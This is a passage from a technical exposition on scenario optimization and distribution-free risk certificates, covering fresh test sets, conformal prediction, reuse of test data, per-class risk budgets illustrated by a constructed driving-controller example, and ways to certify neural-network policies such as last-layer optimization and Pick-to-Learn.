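An even split roughly halves the certified risk in both problems, and the regions are about as large as those built from all 3,000 scenarios. Very uneven splits do badly. Ten design scenarios give a region that misses most of the new states, and ten test scenarios certify only 87.4% even if the design passes all of them. A designer who tries nine splits and reports the best must multiply β by nine, but this correction makes little difference here.

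The fresh test was also much faster. Finding the complexity meant solving the program again with one scenario left out at a time, which took about 22 minutes for the oscillator and 5.5 hours for the quadrotor. Designing and testing took less than a minute in both cases.

In another experiment, Dietrich and colleagues enclosed whole trajectories in a tube, using 1,500 scenarios for the design and 1,500 for the test. In 138 test scenarios, the trajectory left the tube at one or more time steps, which gives a certified ε of 14.4%. The program as printed constrains a sum over all time steps, so a certificate from the design data would have covered only that sum. With fresh test scenarios, a designer can check the actual requirement, even if the optimizer cannot handle it.

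### Moving one threshold: conformal prediction

A designer can also use a fresh sample to improve a design slightly and keep the benefit of a fresh test. In split conformal prediction, the designer fixes the shape of a prediction set and scores each new scenario, for example by its distance from the centre. The designer then moves the boundary to leave out a chosen number of the highest-scoring scenarios.

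In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) show that ranking the scores is a scenario program with one variable, the threshold. Each score is a lower limit on the threshold, and the designer discards the k highest scores. Calafiore's later paper has the same title.

The barrier problem already has this form, with the water level as the score and the barrier height as the threshold, so the general theorem is exact here too. With 552 scenarios and 93 discards, the usual conformal guarantee is the mean risk of 17%. Someone who builds only one barrier needs the 20% scenario certificate instead.

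In the regression example, the designer could fit the centre curve on one sample and then use 2,000 new points to set the half-width, leaving out the 90 points farthest from the curve. If the designer fixes k = 90 beforehand, the certified ε is 8.1%, the same as for a frozen strip that misses 90 new points. If the designer looks at the new points before choosing k, the certificate must cover all 2,001 possible values of k, and ε rises to just under 8.9%.

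In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) built ellipsoids around oscillator states from 1,500 scenarios, then compared a fresh test with conformal prediction over 50 trials at β = 10⁻⁹. The conformal method took its number of violations from the test data, so they divided β by the number of values that count could take. This correction explains why conformal prediction certified a larger ε. With 1,500 fresh scenarios, the average certified ε was 2.26% for the fresh test and 2.80% for conformal prediction. With 15,000, the averages were 0.73% and 0.84%.

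With 72,347 scenarios and ε = 5%, conformal prediction and the one-variable scenario program produced nearly identical sets, and the scenario program discarded 3,231 scenarios. With 1,047 scenarios and the same ε, the scenario program discarded only 6 and reduced the volume of the ellipsoid by 0.2, while conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2.

The smaller comparison is uneven. The conformal threshold leaves out the 51 highest scores, which certifies a risk of about 10% at β = 10⁻⁹, whereas the scenario set has a certificate for 5%. The scenario set's 6 discards also come from Campi and Garatti's rough planning formula. Solving their original condition allows 15, so the set could have been smaller with the same certificate.

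In their 2026 comparison, Dietrich and colleagues recommend the fresh test for a tight bound with few assumptions, and scenario optimization for finding a design and its guarantee together. They consider conformal prediction useful when the original set is poor, but say the one-variable scenario program can make the same adjustment with fewer samples. This seems right for certificates with a very small β, but conformal prediction needs far less data when the guarantee only has to hold on average.

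### Using the same test again

The binomial bound assumes that the test scenarios had no influence on the design. This is no longer true if the designer revises a failed design and tests it again on the same scenarios. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on what the designer learns from each test.

If the designer learns only whether each design passed and stops at the first pass, each later design is tried only after all earlier ones have failed. The test scenarios therefore affect when the search stops, but not which design comes next. With at most M designs, the probability of passing one that is too risky is at most Mβ. If the designer also learns the number of failures, each test on 2,000 scenarios has 2,001 possible results. Three such results allow about 8 billion possible fourth designs, which raises the bound for that design from a β of 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.8. If the designer sees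 which scenarios failed and repairs the design to handle them, the test scenarios are being used as design scenarios.

Dwork and colleagues propose two ways to reuse a test set more safely. One of them, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions about the test data and relies on most answers being the expected one. If a designer asks up to 1,000 questions and stops at the first unexpected answer, there are only 1,001 possible sequences of answers, and β grows from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷. Blum and Hardt used the same reasoning to keep a machine learning competition's leaderboard accurate while participants adapted their models to earlier results.

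Thresholdout compares the average result on the design data with the average on the test data. If the two are close, it confirms only that they are, and otherwise it returns a noisy value. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the designer does not overfit too often. This limit on overfitting matters because Hardt and Ullman, and Steinke and Ullman, proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² questions on n data points if an adversary who knows the true distribution chooses them adaptively.

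A designer with a simulator can instead draw new test scenarios for every revision. Each test is then fresh, whatever the designer learned from earlier ones, and the β values add up. Repeating the test on an unchanged design until it passes also adds β each time, and the certificate should list the failed tests as well as the passed one.

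## Finding out where the permitted failures fall

A certificate with ε = 9.8% limits how often the design fails, but not in which situations it fails. The failures may be scattered at random, or the design may fail every time in one kind of situation that makes up a few percent of P. An optimizer that discards scenarios to improve the objective tends to produce the second outcome, because discarding the most demanding scenarios helps most, and these often have a common cause.

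### Sixty pedestrian drives among 2,000

In a constructed example, a carmaker tunes five parameters of a driving controller on 2,000 recorded drives to minimize travel time. Each drive imposes a convex constraint that the car keep a safe clearance. Sixty of the drives, or 3%, include a pedestrian close to the road. With k = 90 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the general bound gives ε = 9.8%, as in the regression example.

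Suppose one parameter is the speed on narrow streets. The pedestrian drives require speeds below a limit that varies from 25 to 30 km/h, and the other 1,940 drives allow 50 km/h or more. With every drive enforced, the controller drives at 25 km/h. Discarding 59 of the pedestrian drives raises this to at most 30 km/h, but discarding the sixtieth as well raises it to 50, so most of the gain comes only when the whole class is discarded. The greedy rule also discards all 60, because it always removes the drive with the lowest limit. The other 30 discards then raise the speed a little above 50.

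The final design violates all 90 discarded drives, as the theorem requires, so the certificate is valid. But the design fails in all 60 sampled drives with a pedestrian. If those drives are typical, it will fail in nearly every drive with a pedestrian, and these failures will account for only about 3 of the permitted 9.8 percentage points. The certificate limits the failure rate averaged over all drives, which may be good enough for a passenger, but a pedestrian meets the car only in the situations where it fails.

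Penalizing violations does not prevent this. If speed is the only variable and each km/h adds one unit to the objective, a slack-penalized program with ρ = 1/90.5 still violates the constraints from the same 90 drives, however large the violations are.

Anyone who reads a certificate can work out which classes of situation are exposed. The optimizer can discard a whole class if the sample contains at most k scenarios from it, which here means any class that makes up at most 4.5% of the sample. For a class with probability p under P, the certificate implies only that the design fails in at most a fraction ε/p of that class's situations. This bound is informative only if p is larger than ε. Even for a class that makes up 20% of all drives, the bound is 49%.

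### Inspecting the discarded scenarios

The easiest remedy is to examine the discarded scenarios and publish them with the certificate. If discarding were unrelated to the presence of pedestrians, about 2.7 of the 90 discarded scenarios would include a pedestrian on average.

| Class | Sampled | Discarded | Share of class discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the road | 60 | 60 | 100% |
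| All other drives | 1,940 | 30 | 1.5% |

A useful list gives the class of each discarded scenario and how badly the design fails in it. Designers who use the slack program already have most of this, because the support list that Wooding and colleagues compute to find the complexity contains every scenario the design violates.

If the carmaker sees the table and decides that the controller must handle all 60 pedestrian drives, it can make the optimizer discard 90 other drives instead. The certificate stays at 9.8%, because the general bound holds for any choice of 90 discards, but the travel time gets worse. If the carmaker instead keeps only the 30 ordinary discards, the certified ε falls to about 5%, but this design needs its own share of β because k has changed.

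Inspection can't reveal a class of drives that the sample missed. A class that makes up 0.1% of all drives has a 13.5% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,000. Also, a design that satisfies all 60 pedestrian drives in the sample may still fail in many other pedestrian drives, since 60 is a small sample.

### A separate budget for each class

A designer who wants a guarantee about pedestrians needs a certificate for pedestrian situations alone, with its own scenarios, ε and number of discards. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari, 2013) develops the theory for problems with several uncertain constraints. The method draws a separate sample for each constraint and chooses its size according to that constraint's risk level. The simplest alternative is to merge all the constraints into one and apply the strictest risk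 level to it, which is wasteful if the levels differ widely.

The bound for one class follows from the basic bound. If we fix the scenarios of all the other classes, we have an ordinary scenario program in which only the pedestrian scenarios are random, so the basic bound limits the pedestrian risk. This is true whatever the other scenarios are, so it is also true when they are random. Schildbach and colleagues draw all samples from a single distribution, but the argument also works if the pedestrian scenarios come only from pedestrian situations.

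The table shows how many pedestrian scenarios the controller needs, with five variables, no pedestrian discards and β = 10⁻¹⁰. The third column assumes the carmaker has to find these scenarios by recording ordinary drives. The last column gives the number of fresh pedestrian scenarios a finished design would have to pass without failure to get the same limit.

| Pedestrian scenarios in the design | Certified risk in pedestrian situations | Drives to record | Fresh test scenarios |
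|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 44.5% | 2,000 | 40 |
| 326 | 10% | about 10,900 | 219 |
| 667 | 5% | about 22,200 | 449 |
| 3,394 | 1% | about 113,000 | 2,292 |

The 60 drives in the original sample therefore guarantee very little, even if the design satisfies all of them. Accepting β = 10⁻⁵ for this class lowers the limit only from 44.5% to 30%. The third column is irrelevant if a simulator can generate pedestrian situations directly and the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

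The required sample can be smaller if the constraint involves only some of the decision variables. Schildbach and colleagues define the support rank of a constraint as the number of dimensions of the decision space that it can restrict, and show that it can replace d. If pedestrian clearance depends on only two of the controller's five parameters, 2,621 scenarios are enough for a 1% limit, instead of 3,394. The reduction is largest in problems with many stages, such as production planning, where a constraint on next week's stock involves only the decisions made before then.

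Scenarios can also be discarded in this setting, with a separate count for each constraint. A class with 2,000 scenarios and 90 discards has a certified risk of 9.8% within that class. But the proof above requires the rest of the program to stay fixed while the pedestrian scenarios vary, and it changes if the optimizer sees those scenarios before choosing its ordinary discards. The safe order is to choose the ordinary discards from the ordinary drives alone, then add the pedestrian constraints and solve again. If the final design satisfies some of the ordinary discards, the certificate for ordinary drives requires the version of the general bound that sums over the possible numbers of violated scenarios.

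### Adding certificates together

Calafiore gives a rule for combining certificates. Suppose that, for each requirement i, a certificate limits the probability of breaking it to εᵢ with confidence 1 − βᵢ. Then the probability of breaking at least one requirement is at most the sum of the εᵢ, with confidence at least 1 minus the sum of the βᵢ. The proof uses the union bound twice, once for the samples and once for the new situation. The rule holds even when the requirements are strongly dependent and the certificates come from the same scenarios.

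Calafiore's product formula gives a slightly lower total if the requirements are independent, which is hard to check. For ten requirements at 1% each, the total is 9.6% instead of 10%.

The rule adds probabilities over all situations, so the designer must first multiply each class's limit by the share of situations in that class. With a limit of 1% in pedestrian situations, which make up 3% of drives, and 9.8% in the others, the total is 0.03 × 1% + 0.97 × 9.8%, or about 9.5%. If the shares are unknown, the total is still at most 9.8%, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged.

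Calafiore proposes the rule for dividing a risk budget among outputs or time steps, for example when a controller must keep a vehicle inside a safe region at each of several future moments. Dividing the budget makes the thresholds more conservative, because a smaller ε needs a proportionally larger safety margin and every threshold needs its own margin. Suppose a designer sets five thresholds, one for each time step, from 2,000 calibration scenarios, and wants a total risk of 10% with β = 10⁻¹⁰. If each threshold gets 2%, it can leave out only the 5 highest scenarios, so all five together leave out at most 25. A single threshold could leave out 90 and still have a certified risk of 8.1%.

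### Certifying a property that the design did not use

Sometimes the designer thinks of a requirement only after finishing the design, or knows it from the start but cannot optimize for it. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) shows how to certify such a requirement from the original scenarios. The design procedure must meet the three consistency conditions for the baseline requirement, the one used in the design. The new requirement can be anything the designer can check in each scenario.

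The counting rule is as follows.

1. Find a list of scenarios that reproduces the design and cannot be shortened, as for the ordinary complexity.
2. Check the finished design against the new requirement in every sampled scenario.
3. Add to the list each scenario in which it fails and that is not already there.
4. Enter the length of the list into the complexity equation in place of s. The resulting ε limits the probability of breaking the new requirement, with confidence 1 − β.

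To prove this, Carè and colleagues pair the design with the number of sampled scenarios that fail the new requirement, and treat the pair as the decision. A further scenario that meets both requirements changes neither the design nor the count. One that breaks the baseline requirement changes the design, and one that breaks only the new requirement raises the count by one without changing the design. The pair therefore meets the consistency conditions, so the bound based on the observed complexity applies to it.

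Carè and colleagues first consider a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft with seven uncertain parameters. The controller minimizes an upper limit on a cost that combines deviations from steady flight with control effort. With 2,000 scenarios, the optimal limit is 12.04. Four scenarios determine the design, and with β = 10⁻⁷, at most 1.53% of aircraft break the baseline constraint. Carè and colleagues then ask how often the cost stays below 9.63, which is 20% below the optimal limit. They use a stricter constraint that keeps the cost below 9.63 whenever it is satisfied, and 71 of the 2,000 scenarios violate it. They add the four scenarios that determine the design, enter the total of 75 into the equation, and conclude that at most 6.94% of aircraft will have a cost above 9.63.

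The count could have been 71, because the four scenarios that determine the design are already among those 71. They lie exactly at the limit of the baseline constraint, so they necessarily break the stricter one. A count of 71 lowers the bound to about 6.7%.

The basic theorem bounds the probability of breaking either requirement, which is at least as large as the new requirement's risk. The list in step 3 always contains the list from step 1, so the result is never below the bound for the baseline requirement, even when the new requirement covers only severe failures. Suppose the carmaker uses a slack-penalized program with 2,000 drives, and the complexity is 95, which certifies a bound of 8.9% at β = 10⁻¹⁰. Even if the finished controller hits a pedestrian in none of the 2,000 drives, the certified bound on the probability of hitting one is still 8.9%, the same as for a minor loss of clearance.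 A fresh test on 2,000 drives with no collisions would lower it to about 1.14%.

Later theorems add a lower limit on the risk of breaking the new requirement, if the baseline problem is non-degenerate. When breaking the baseline requirement always means breaking the new one too, this is the lower limit from the two-sided equation. Otherwise the designer must subtract the upper limit on the baseline risk from it. The upper limits stay as high as before. The lower limit can show that the new requirement fails more often than the baseline one. A designer who wants to show that severe failures are rarer than mild ones therefore has to make avoiding severe failures the baseline requirement and check for mild ones afterwards. This is often awkward because the optimization then doesn't account for mild failures.

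The second example of Carè and colleagues does separate two risks. The task is to design a controller that balances an inverted pendulum whose mass, length and friction are uncertain. The closed-loop poles, which are the roots of a polynomial, determine how quickly and smoothly the pendulum settles, and should lie in a certain region of the complex plane. Optimizing their location directly is difficult, so the example uses a linear program to keep the polynomial's coefficients close to those of a polynomial with good roots. Eight scenarios determine the design. With β = 10⁻⁵, the coefficients leave the range found in the design with probability at most 1.64%, while the poles leave the desired region with probability at least 5.07%.

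The paper gives the upper limit for the poles as 13.56%, but it prints the length of the list as 199 in one place and 193 in another. Solving the two-sided equation shows that the lower limit corresponds to a length of 199 and the upper limit to 193. Using 199 for both limits gives an interval of 5.07% to 13.91%.

Carè and colleagues also test less demanding regions. If the pendulum is allowed to settle about 75% more slowly, only 14 scenarios count and the risk is at most 2.17%. Each region tested needs its own share of β.

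The same method can describe the whole distribution of a cost. The designer chooses a grid of cost levels, treats staying below each level as a new requirement, and multiplies β by the number of levels. Carè and colleagues apply this to two designs that steer an uncertain system towards a target, each based on 1,000 scenarios. The first enforces every scenario and ends within 0.15 of the target in all of them. The second allows violations at a penalty, ends within 0.07 in all but 18, and usually gets much closer than the first. They note that the second may have a heavier tail of large misses. However, their grid stops at the second design's own limit of 0.07, and extending it would not help much, because the bound for any higher level can't be smaller than the bound for 0.07. The designer therefore needs fresh scenarios to find out how bad the permitted failures are.

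### Joint limits for several criteria

With many requirements, adding up the separate risk limits soon gives a total above 100%. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* avoids this by limiting all the risks together. It assumes that each requirement has its own independent sample, that the design procedure is consistent, and that the problem is non-degenerate.

Separate certificates for two criteria confine the pair of risks (V₁, V₂) to a rectangle. At its top corner both risks are as high as their limits allow, which would require two independent samples to be misleading at the same time. The collective theory produces regions that exclude this corner. Depending on how the designer distributes β in the proof, the region is rounded, nearly rectangular or a diagonal band. The band is the easiest to compute. For m criteria, it consists of all risks for which

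(1 − V₁)(1 − V₂)…(1 − V_m) ≥ t,

where t solves an equation in one unknown, much like the complexity equation. Within this region the sum of the risks is largest when they are all equal, so the probability of breaking at least one criterion is at most m(1 − t^(1/m)).

The difference is large in the paper's examples with β = 10⁻⁷. (The printed table has its two column headings the wrong way round.)

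| Criteria | Scenarios per criterion | Support scenarios per criterion | Sum of separate limits | Collective limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 4 | 21.6% | 5.44% |
| 40 | 1,500 | 1 | 69.7% | 5.45% |
| 60 | 1,500 | 1 | over 100% | 7.27% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 1 | 90.7% | 5.36% |

For a convex program, the designer can compute a limit before drawing any scenarios, because all the criteria together have at most d support scenarios. With five variables, 2,000 scenarios per criterion and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the limit on the joint risk is 2.0% for one criterion and stays below 2.03% for any number of criteria. Adding separate limits for 100 criteria would give a total above 100%.

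The collective limit bounds only the total, so it gives less information than the separate limits about where failures fall. In the first row of the table, each criterion has a separate limit of about 2.2%, but the band allows one criterion a risk of up to 5.3% if the other nine have none. If one of the ten criteria is the clearance from pedestrians, its separate limit is the more useful number. The designer can report both kinds of limit, with β/2 for each.

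### What the observed complexity cannot guarantee

The certificate's confidence refers to all the samples that could have been drawn, including those with a different complexity. A designer who solves a problem and finds a complexity of 5 therefore cannot use the certificate to conclude that, given this complexity, the risk is probably low. In 2023, Garatti and Campi proved in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that no useful conditional guarantee can hold for every P.

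The counterexample has two variables. Each scenario requires the decision to lie above a curve, and the aim is to find the lowest point above all the sampled curves. The curve is V-shaped with probability 1 − q and U-shaped with probability q. The V-shaped curves are all higher than the U-shaped ones and are shifted sideways relative to each other. Normally the sample contains several V-shaped curves, and two of them determine the solution. The complexity is 1 only if the sample contains at most one V-shaped curve. The solution then violates almost all other V-shaped curves, so its risk is at least 1 − q.

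With q = 0.1, every design with a complexity of 1 therefore fails in at least 90% of new situations, although such a low complexity looks like a sign of safety. Lowering q further brings the risk arbitrarily close to 100%. This does not contradict the certificate, because with 20 scenarios a complexity of 1 occurs with probability 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. The bound from the observed complexity can be wrong in all such rare samples while its total failure probability stays at or below β.

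The example also shows that the guarantee can be repaired if the observed complexity isn't too rare. If a given complexity occurs with probability p, then by the definition of conditional probability, the bound fails with probability at most β/p among samples with that complexity. For example, if β = 10⁻¹⁰ and p is at least 1/1000, this probability is at most 10⁻⁷. The designer doesn't know p but may have reason to think it isn't tiny, for instance from having solved similar problems before.

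Garatti and Campi turn this into a Bayesian result. The designer needs a prior only for how often each complexity occurs, which is much easier to state than a prior for P. In non-degenerate problems, the probability that the complexity is h and the risk exceeds ε is at most C(N,h)(1 − ε)^(N−h), whatever P is. Observing a complexity of h therefore makes a high risk improbable, unless the prior gives that complexity almost no probability.

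They test how strong the prior has to be with an example in which q is either 0.1 or 1, and the designer gives q = 1 a prior probability of only one in ten million. If q = 1, the complexity is always 1. A complexity of 1 in 20 scenarios is so much less likely under q = 0.1 that a designer who observes it should be almost certain that q = 1. The risk is then below 40% with a probability of about 99.9%, practically the same as if the designer had been sure of q = 1 from the start. Only a designer who rules out q = 1 completely has no useful limit below 90%.

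Calafiore (2026) shows in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* that the risk given the observed complexity depends on how the distribution of the complexity changes with the sample size. If that distribution is stable, the conditional risk follows the usual beta distribution, as in fully supported problems, where the complexity is always d. If it varies, the beta distribution needs a correction, whose size cannot be determined from the complexity of a single sample.

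The same reasoning applies to anything else a designer or auditor notices in the sample. Suppose a quarter of all driving is at night, but none of the 2,000 recorded drives are. Under independent sampling, this would happen with probability about 10⁻²⁵⁰, so β = 10⁻¹⁰ gives no protection in such a case. An auditor who finds this should conclude that the drives were not independent draws from P and reject the certificate.

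## Certifying learned policies and other models with many parameters

Training a neural network adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights. If every weight counts toward d, the number of decision variables, the bounds that depend on d give no useful certificate. A designer can instead optimize only a few weights, train the network so that few scenarios determine it, or test the finished network on new scenarios.

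### Why counting the weights fails

The basic bound holds because a convex program in d variables has at most d support constraints. Training a network is not a convex problem, and without convexity there can be more than d. Suppose a driver wants the parking space closest to a door, and each scenario is a day on which another car occupies one space. In ten recorded days, the other car stood once in each of spaces 1 to 10, so the closest space that was free every day is number 11. Leaving out any one of these days would make a closer space available, so all ten scenarios are support constraints, although the problem has only one variable.

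A very flexible decision can satisfy every sampled scenario and fail in every new one. In *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) give the example of a designer who observes N symbols and looks for the smallest set that contains them all. If each possible symbol has probability zero, the next one is always new, so the violation probability is 1 however large N is. A network that memorizes its training data can fail in the same way.

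Even if the basic bound applied to networks, it would need an enormous sample. With a million weights and at most a million scenarios, the binomial sum includes almost every possible outcome, so the bound certifies practically nothing. With β = 10⁻¹⁰, certifying ε = 10% would take about 10.06 million scenarios, and ε = 1% about 100.6 million. Nearly all of this requirement comes from the number of weights, d. Letting the optimizer discard 90 scenarios would add a combinatorial factor of about 10⁴⁰² but raise the requirement for ε = 10% only to about 10.4 million.

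Counting bits gives a bound that does not require convexity. A million weights of 32 bits each can form at most 2^(32,000,000) different networks. A network with risk above ε satisfies all N scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, so a union bound over all the networks requires about 210 million scenarios for ε = 10%.

Other researchers use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with the scenario approach and finds that the VC approach covers more kinds of model but typically needs more samples.

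### Optimizing only the last layer

The classical bound does apply if the designer freezes most of the network and the remaining problem is convex. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, do this for systems described by stochastic differential equations, in which random noise continually disturbs the motion. A controller should bring the system to a goal before it enters an unsafe region. To show that it does, they look for a function h of the system's state and a number c with four properties:

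- h is never negative.
- h is at most 1 at every starting state.
- h is at least c at every unsafe state.
- Everywhere else outside the goal, h decreases on average as the system moves.

If all four conditions hold, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/c. A quantity that starts at 1 or below, never becomes negative and decreases on average has probability at most 1/c of ever reaching c. Control engineers call a function like h a certificate, but it differs from a scenario certificate. Here h is a neural network, and the method has two stages.

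1. Train h by any method, for example by penalizing violations at sampled states. Then freeze every layer except the last.
2. Sample N states and choose the last layer's weights and c so that c is as large as possible and the four conditions hold at every sampled state.

The output of h and its average rate of change depend linearly on the last layer's weights, so the second stage is a linear program. The table compares the results for one million states and β = 10⁻⁹ with those of another method by Kong and colleagues, which divides the state space into cells and proves that the conditions hold everywhere. Geometric Brownian motion is a standard test system in which the noise grows with the state.

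| System | Time, proof for all states | Time, scenario program | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, 2 dimensions | 7 minutes | 30 seconds | 0.0056% |
| Geometric Brownian motion, 5 dimensions | 32 hours | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
| Geometric Brownian motion, 10 dimensions | Not attempted | 94 seconds | 0.013% |

The sample-size formula printed in the paper would give values of ε nearly 40% higher than those reported. The reported values match the basic bound with d = 18 or d = 66, which counts the 16 or 64 weights of the last layer, a bias and c. Optimizing these few variables was necessary because in every case the first-stage function violated a condition in at least one sampled state.

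The basic bound requires new states in the second stage. If the first stage had used them, the frozen layers would depend on the sample, and 66 would no longer cover everything the optimizer had fitted to it. Kong and colleagues state their theorem for networks trained beforehand, but they do not say whether they drew new states for the second stage. In the ten-dimensional example, the frozen layers contain 4,864 weights, or about 156,000 bits at 32 bits each. Treating all these bits as feedback from the same million states would raise the certified ε from 0.013% to about 10.3%. Drawing new states takes almost no effort here, so a designer should do so and record that the first stage did not use them.

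Even with new states, ε limits only the share of states, weighted by the sampling distribution, at which h may break one of its conditions, not the probability that the controller fails. Kong and colleagues say that the probability 1 − 1/c is guaranteed only if h also meets its conditions at those states.

In ten dimensions, a region with probability 0.013% can surround the goal. The state space is a cube from −100 to 100 in every coordinate, and the goal is a smaller cube from −25 to 25. The sampling puts 70% of the probability on ordinary states, so the region can fill the whole shell between the goal and a cube from −42 to 42. Every path from the starting states to the goal crosses this shell, so the certificate does not rule out that h fails its conditions somewhere on every successful path.

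If the designer can bound how quickly the conditions change from one state to the next (a Lipschitz constant), a dense enough sample can guarantee that they also hold between the sampled states. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of guarantee separately from statistical ones. Some of these methods need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. If the designer can simulate the system, it is simpler to run a fresh test on whole trajectories from random starting states, which directly bounds the probability that the controller fails.

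### Certifying non-convex decisions

Instead of limiting the number of support constraints in advance, Campi and colleagues look for a small list of sampled scenarios that reproduces the decision. Their theorem covers any deterministic procedure whose decision satisfies every sampled scenario, including a numerical algorithm that stops at a suboptimal solution. If s of the N scenarios are enough to reproduce the decision, then with confidence 1 − β its risk is at most

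ε(s) = 1 − [β / (N · C(N,s))]^(1/(N−s)), for s below N.

The proof is another union bound. Given only a fixed group of s scenarios, the procedure makes a particular decision. If that decision's risk exceeds ε(s), it satisfies the other N − s scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε(s))^(N−s). There are C(N,s) such groups, and the formula for ε(s) makes their bounds add up to β/N for each s.

Campi and colleagues tested the theorem on a controller that must bring an uncertain system close to the origin in eight steps, choosing each input from the integers between −5 and 5. An earlier theory for problems with integer variables guarantees only that at most 511 scenarios determine the result, which is too many for a useful certificate from 1,000 scenarios. After solving the problem, they found that three scenarios determined the result, which gave a certified ε of 3.9% with β = 10⁻⁶. In 100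 repetitions with new samples, three to seven scenarios determined the result, the certified ε stayed below 6%, and the bound held every time.

This theorem is looser than Garatti and Campi's later bound for consistent procedures. With 2,000 scenarios, a list of 95 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, it gives an upper bound of 19.3%, compared with 8.9% for the later result. The difference arises because the 2018 proof does not use the second consistency condition, which requires the decision to stay the same when a new scenario that it satisfies is added.

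Ordinary network training does not meet this condition. It adjusts the weights for every scenario, including ones the network already handles well, so removing almost any scenario changes the final weights. The only list that reproduces the network is usually the full sample, and both bounds then give ε = 100%. Searching for a shorter list is also slow, because the simplest method retrains the network once per scenario.

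### Training on the hardest scenarios

Some learning methods, such as support vector machines, automatically produce a model that depends on only part of the data. According to *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025), no such method existed for deep networks until recently. In 2024, Paccagnan and colleagues proposed Pick-to-Learn, which places an outer loop around any training method. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes its steps.

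1. Start with an initial model and an empty list.
2. Evaluate the current model on every scenario that is not on the list.
3. If the error is below a fixed threshold in all of them, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the scenario with the largest error to the list, train the model on the list alone, and return to step 2.

In classification, the usual error measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With a threshold of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, the final model gives the correct class more than half of the probability for every scenario outside the list, so it classifies all of those scenarios correctly.

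Running the loop on only the scenarios in the final list would reproduce the model. The largest error at each step would belong to the same scenario as before, so the loop would pick the same scenarios in the same order. This requires the designer to fix the random seed, the initial model and the tie-breaking rule beforehand.

A scenario that the final model handles well could still have changed the run if an earlier model handled it badly. We can solve this as Romao and colleagues do for the cascade, by treating the whole run as the decision. A new scenario then counts as a violation if the loop would have picked it at any step. With this definition, the procedure meets the consistency conditions, and the bound based on the observed complexity applies with s equal to the length of the list. The bound also covers the final model's failures, because the loop would have picked any new scenario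 on which the final model's error is above the threshold.

Suppose a designer has 60,000 scenarios and the loop stops with 600 on the list. With β = 10⁻¹⁰, the certified ε is 1.3%, regardless of how many weights the network has. The 2018 bound would give 5.5%. A test on 10,000 new scenarios with 50 failures would certify 1.1%. Pick-to-Learn is therefore most useful when the designer can't spare or generate test scenarios.

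The loop takes much more computation than ordinary training. In this example, it trains the network 600 times and evaluates it on nearly the whole sample each time. Adding several scenarios per round reduces the computation. When each evaluation requires a simulation, even finding the largest error is slow. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) replaces the exact ranking of errors with an approximate one and uses conformal prediction to calibrate it.

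### Better bounds for a known list length

If the designer can prove in advance that d scenarios always suffice to reproduce the decision, a tighter bound applies. Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, assumes that the decision satisfies all the scenarios, that their order is irrelevant, and that adding a satisfied scenario changes nothing. The probability that the risk exceeds ε is then at most

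C(N,d) / C(m,d) · (1 − ε)^(N−m),

for whichever m between d and N gives the lowest value.

The proof fixes d positions in the sample and m − d others. Berger's construction gives each sample exactly one determining list, so the d chosen scenarios determine the decision for these m scenarios with probability 1/C(m,d). If the decision's risk exceeds ε, it satisfies the remaining N − m scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−m). Summing over the C(N,d) possible choices of d positions gives the bound. Older compression bounds correspond to m = d, which doesn't use the fact that only one group of d scenarios can be the determining list.

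The table shows the certified ε for 2,000 scenarios and β = 10⁻¹⁰.

| List length d | Older compression bound | Berger's bound | Basic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 12.2% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

Berger's bound comes close to the basic one without requiring convexity or non-degeneracy, so it also covers rounded measurements and repeated scenarios. It does not apply directly to Pick-to-Learn, because the length of the list is not known in advance.

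Berger also extends the result to discarded scenarios, but this version is weak when k is large. With k = 90 and d = 5, it certifies 19.5%. An older bound by Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros, which Berger restates, does much better. The retained scenarios contain d that determine the decision, and among the other N − d scenarios the decision violates at most the k discarded ones. The probability of a risk above ε is therefore at most

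C(N,d) · Σ C(N−d,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−d−i), with i running from 0 to k.

This certifies 11.0% in the same example and does not require the designer to show that the decision violates every discarded scenario. Campi and Garatti's theorem, which has that requirement, certifies 9.8%. Margellos and colleagues also assumed that the decision violates every discarded scenario, but Berger notes that their proof does not use this assumption.

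### Policies tested across many tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding good outcomes. Developers often train one policy for many tasks, such as walking with different body weights or driving in different weather. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for certifying how often such a policy performs well enough in a new task. The method tests the finished policy on fresh tasks, so the number of parameters in the policy doesn't matter.

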